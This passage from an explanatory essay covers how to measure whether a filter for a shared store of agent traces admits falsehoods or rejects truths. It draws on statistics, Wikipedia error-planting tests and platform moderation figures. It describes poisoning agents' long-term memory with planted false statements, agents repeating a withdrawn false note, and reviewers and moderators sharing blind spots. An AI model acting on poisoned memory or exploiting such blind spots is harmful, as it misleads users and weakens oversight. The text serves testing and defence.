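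Planted truths can also cause trouble. In 2009 some experienced Wikipedia editors posed as newcomers and wrote acceptable articles to see how patrollers would treat them. Davis (2009) reported in *Newbie treatment at Criteria for speedy deletion/Olaf Davis* that patrollers had tagged both of his articles for speedy deletion. An administrator declined one request, and the patroller who had made the other withdrew it. *Discussion report* (Dank, Hiding and Backslash Forwardslash, 2009) describes complaints that the experiment was disruptive and was driving some people away from patrolling. Another tester, Durova, admitted in *Newbie treatment at Criteria for speedy deletion/Durova* that it was tempting to provoke a reaction, because having an article tagged was more exciting than having it accepted. Writing all the traces beforehand would probably help, as would telling reviewers that tests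 take place, but not when.

### What 5 out of 50 means

Suppose 5 of 50 planted falsehoods pass. The best estimate of the false-admission rate is 10%, but 50 is a small sample. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Here it runs from about 3.3%, at which five or more falsehoods would pass only 2.5% of the time, to about 21.8%, at which five or fewer would pass only 2.5% of the time. If a store receives 200 false traces, the filter would admit between about 7 and 44 of them.

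| Planted falsehoods | Number that pass | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 0–7% |
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 3–22% |
| 500 | 50 | 10% | 7.5–13% |

A filter with a perfect score on 50 traces could still admit 14 bad ones out of 200. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions. That should be enough to expose a careless reviewer, but if one filter passes five of 50 falsehoods and another passes two, the difference could easily be due to chance.

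The calculation also assumes that each planted trace is an independent test, which the 16 ads probably weren't. TikTok told Global Witness that its systems had flagged all 16 as possible political ads and sent them for further review, where one moderator mistakenly approved them. If so, the result is closer to one observation of one moderator than to 16 observations of TikTok. Spreading the planted traces over several reviewers and days reduces this problem.

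Results may not carry over to other material either. YouTube stopped 14 of the 16 ads in Ireland, but it had approved every ad in a similar Global Witness test before India's elections the same year. A filter that works well on venue bookings may likewise work badly on software faults.

### Auditing the rejected traces

An audit of real rejections can find surprising true claims that the tester didn't think to plant. In the invented store, a majority of five independent reviewers rejects about 130 true traces and 167 false ones. If outsiders reviewed 50 of these at random, they would find about 22 true ones, or 44%. The 95% interval is 30 to 59%, so the filter has lost between about 90 and 175 true traces. The auditor can mix in some admitted traces so that the outsiders don't assume everything they review is bad.

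Meta regularly audits what it removes from Facebook and Instagram, though with its own labelling process. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how people label a sample of the content against which the company took action. Two people may label the same item, with a third to break ties. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% of these actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026, so 8 or 9% were mistakes. (Meta calls this figure precision, but it is the precision of removals, not of admissions.)

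The company has also given a much smaller figure for its mistakes. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, it said that in the third quarter of 2025 it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, while more than 90% of removals on Facebook and 87% on Instagram were correct. Both claims can be true, because a platform that removes 1% of all posts and is wrong about one removal in ten has wrongly removed 0.1% of all posts. The share of removals that are wrong is more relevant to deciding whether to trust a removal.

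The number of mistakes can also grow while the error rate stays the same. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) points out that this happens when a platform removes more content with the same precision. Meta calculates the number separately for each policy area where it has enough samples, because spam removals greatly outnumber those for violence. The auditor of a shared store should likewise draw a separate sample from any small category that matters, such as reports about the agent that runs the filter, because a general sample of 50 might contain none of them.

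Outsiders make mistakes too, which matters most when wrongful rejections are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rejections were wrong and the outsiders misjudge 5% of traces, whether the rejection was right or wrong. They will recognise about 47 of the 50 but also object to about 47 of the 950 correct rejections, so they will report an error rate of 9.5% when the true rate is 5%. Changes in labelling can also look like changes in the store. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to changes in the training and procedures of the people who label the samples. An auditor who changes the labelling instructions should have some old samples relabelled.

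### Reading the record of appeals

Appeals take less work than an audit, but they aren't a random sample of decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. This is far above Meta's 8 or 9%, probably in part because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. A low number of appeals doesn't prove that a filter is accurate, because some writers never find out about a rejection.

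Even the share of successful appeals can be hard to interpret. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that settles disputes between users and social media platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) records 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026, of which 9,092 (88%) went against the platform. But 7,378 of them were default decisions, which the centre made because the platform hadn't supplied the content. In the 2,907 cases where reviewers saw the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

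That 59% still combines opposite mistakes. The reviewers overturned 52% of the removals they examined and 63% of the decisions to leave content up. Only the 52% concerns false rejection. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives a combined figure of 74% for the year to September 2026. The rise may mean that platforms got worse, or that more people with strong cases complained.

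### Following a trace after publication

Researchers have planted errors in Wikipedia to measure how quickly editors remove them. Alexander Halavais expected his obscure errors to last for some time, but volunteers removed them all within three hours (Route Fifty, 2006). When the philosopher P.D. Magnus planted errors in 2007, editors corrected only between a third and a half of them within 48 hours (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2008). One error they missed, which Magnus lists in *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, was the claim that Bertrand Russell had published poems under the name Christian Bellows.

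How the testers planted the errors may explain some of the difference. An editor who finds one error can check the same user's other edits, and Magnus tried to keep such checks from exposing the other planted errors. Magnus (2023) repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and found "surprisingly similar results".

The median time to correction in the first test was 2 hours 15 minutes, counting only the errors that editors corrected. Editors had corrected no more than half of all the errors after 48 hours, so the median for all the errors was at least 48 hours. A store's operators should therefore report the share of planted falsehoods still in place after a day, a week and a month, along with any average.

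To measure use after withdrawal, the tester waits until agents have read a harmless planted note, withdraws it and checks whether they still use it. Suppose 20 agents read the note about the invented room. After the withdrawal, eight of them get a task in which the room's capacity matters, and six use the false figure. The rate is six out of eight, or 75%. The other 12 agents are left out because they had no opportunity to use the note. A comparison group that never read the note would show how many agents arrive at the same figure by guessing.

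The tester should keep watching for several days, in case an agent uses the figure late. The tester should also search any articles and decisions agents saved in the meantime, because other agents can still pick up the figure from these after the note is gone.

### Figures that look better than they are

A high acceptance rate alone is very weak evidence that a filter works. A perfect filter would accept 80% of the traces in the invented store. A filter that rejected one trace in five at random would also accept 80%, including about 160 of the 200 false ones.

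High agreement between reviewers can be just as uninformative. If two reviewers each approve 95% of traces at random, they agree 90.5% of the time. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) cites research that found the biggest threat to tests with known answers is a very uneven mix of answers. When 95% of the right answers are "yes", a reviewer who always says "yes" scores 95%. Reporting separate scores for planted truths and planted falsehoods solves this, because the same reviewer would score 100% on the truths and 0% on the falsehoods.

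Agreement among reviewers is more informative when it is measured on planted errors. Suppose each of five reviewers misses 30% of these errors. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss the same error about 0.2% of the time, so a test with 50 errors will usually contain no unanimous misses. If they share 40% of their judgements, all five will miss about 12% of the errors, or six of the 50. Several unanimous misses are therefore a strong sign that the reviewers share blind spots.

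A low success rate for attackers can also be misleading, because an agent will repeat few falsehoods if a filter removes the memories it needs to answer questions at all. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) planted false statements in a benchmark that tests agents' long-term memory. A screening program accepted all 360 planted memories, and when they made up 1.2% of the stored material, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. Another defence, which ranked memories by how far their source was trusted, left out every memory needed to answer 120 questions, and accuracy fell to about 4%. The paper therefore recommends measuring how useful the memory remains and reporting false alarms beside the detection rate.

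### The invented store from start to finish

Each stage in the invented store can look good on its own while the whole process does much worse. Of the 200 false traces, about 33 pass the vote of five independent reviewers. If moderators catch 80% of those, about 7 remain. If the moderators tend to miss the same errors as the reviewers, perhaps because they run on the same model, they might catch only 20%, leaving about 26. The vote also rejects about 130 true traces, and if appeals restore half of them, about 65 are still lost.

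| After this stage | False traces in the store, separate blind spots | False traces in the store, shared blind spots | True traces missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Vote | 33 | 33 | 130 |
| Moderation | 7 | 26 | 130 |
| Appeals | 7 | 26 | 65 |

The store with shared blind spots contains nearly four times as many falsehoods as the one with separate blind spots, although their final precision is similar, at 96.6% and 99.1%. The table's figures also depend on moderators removing no true traces and appeals restoring no false ones. If appeals restored one in ten of the 167 false traces that the vote had rejected, another 17 falsehoods would enter the store.

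A tester who gives moderators newly planted falsehoods could easily miss the blind spots that moderators share with reviewers. Moderators might catch 70% of these falsehoods but only 20% of those that reviewers had accepted, which are the only ones they meet in practice. The tester should therefore give moderators falsehoods that reviewers have already accepted. If the tester planted 50, reviewers would accept only about eight, and if moderators caught six of those, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would be 35 to 97%. Getting 50 accepted would take about 300 planted falsehoods, which is a lot of work for reviewers who also have real traces to judge.
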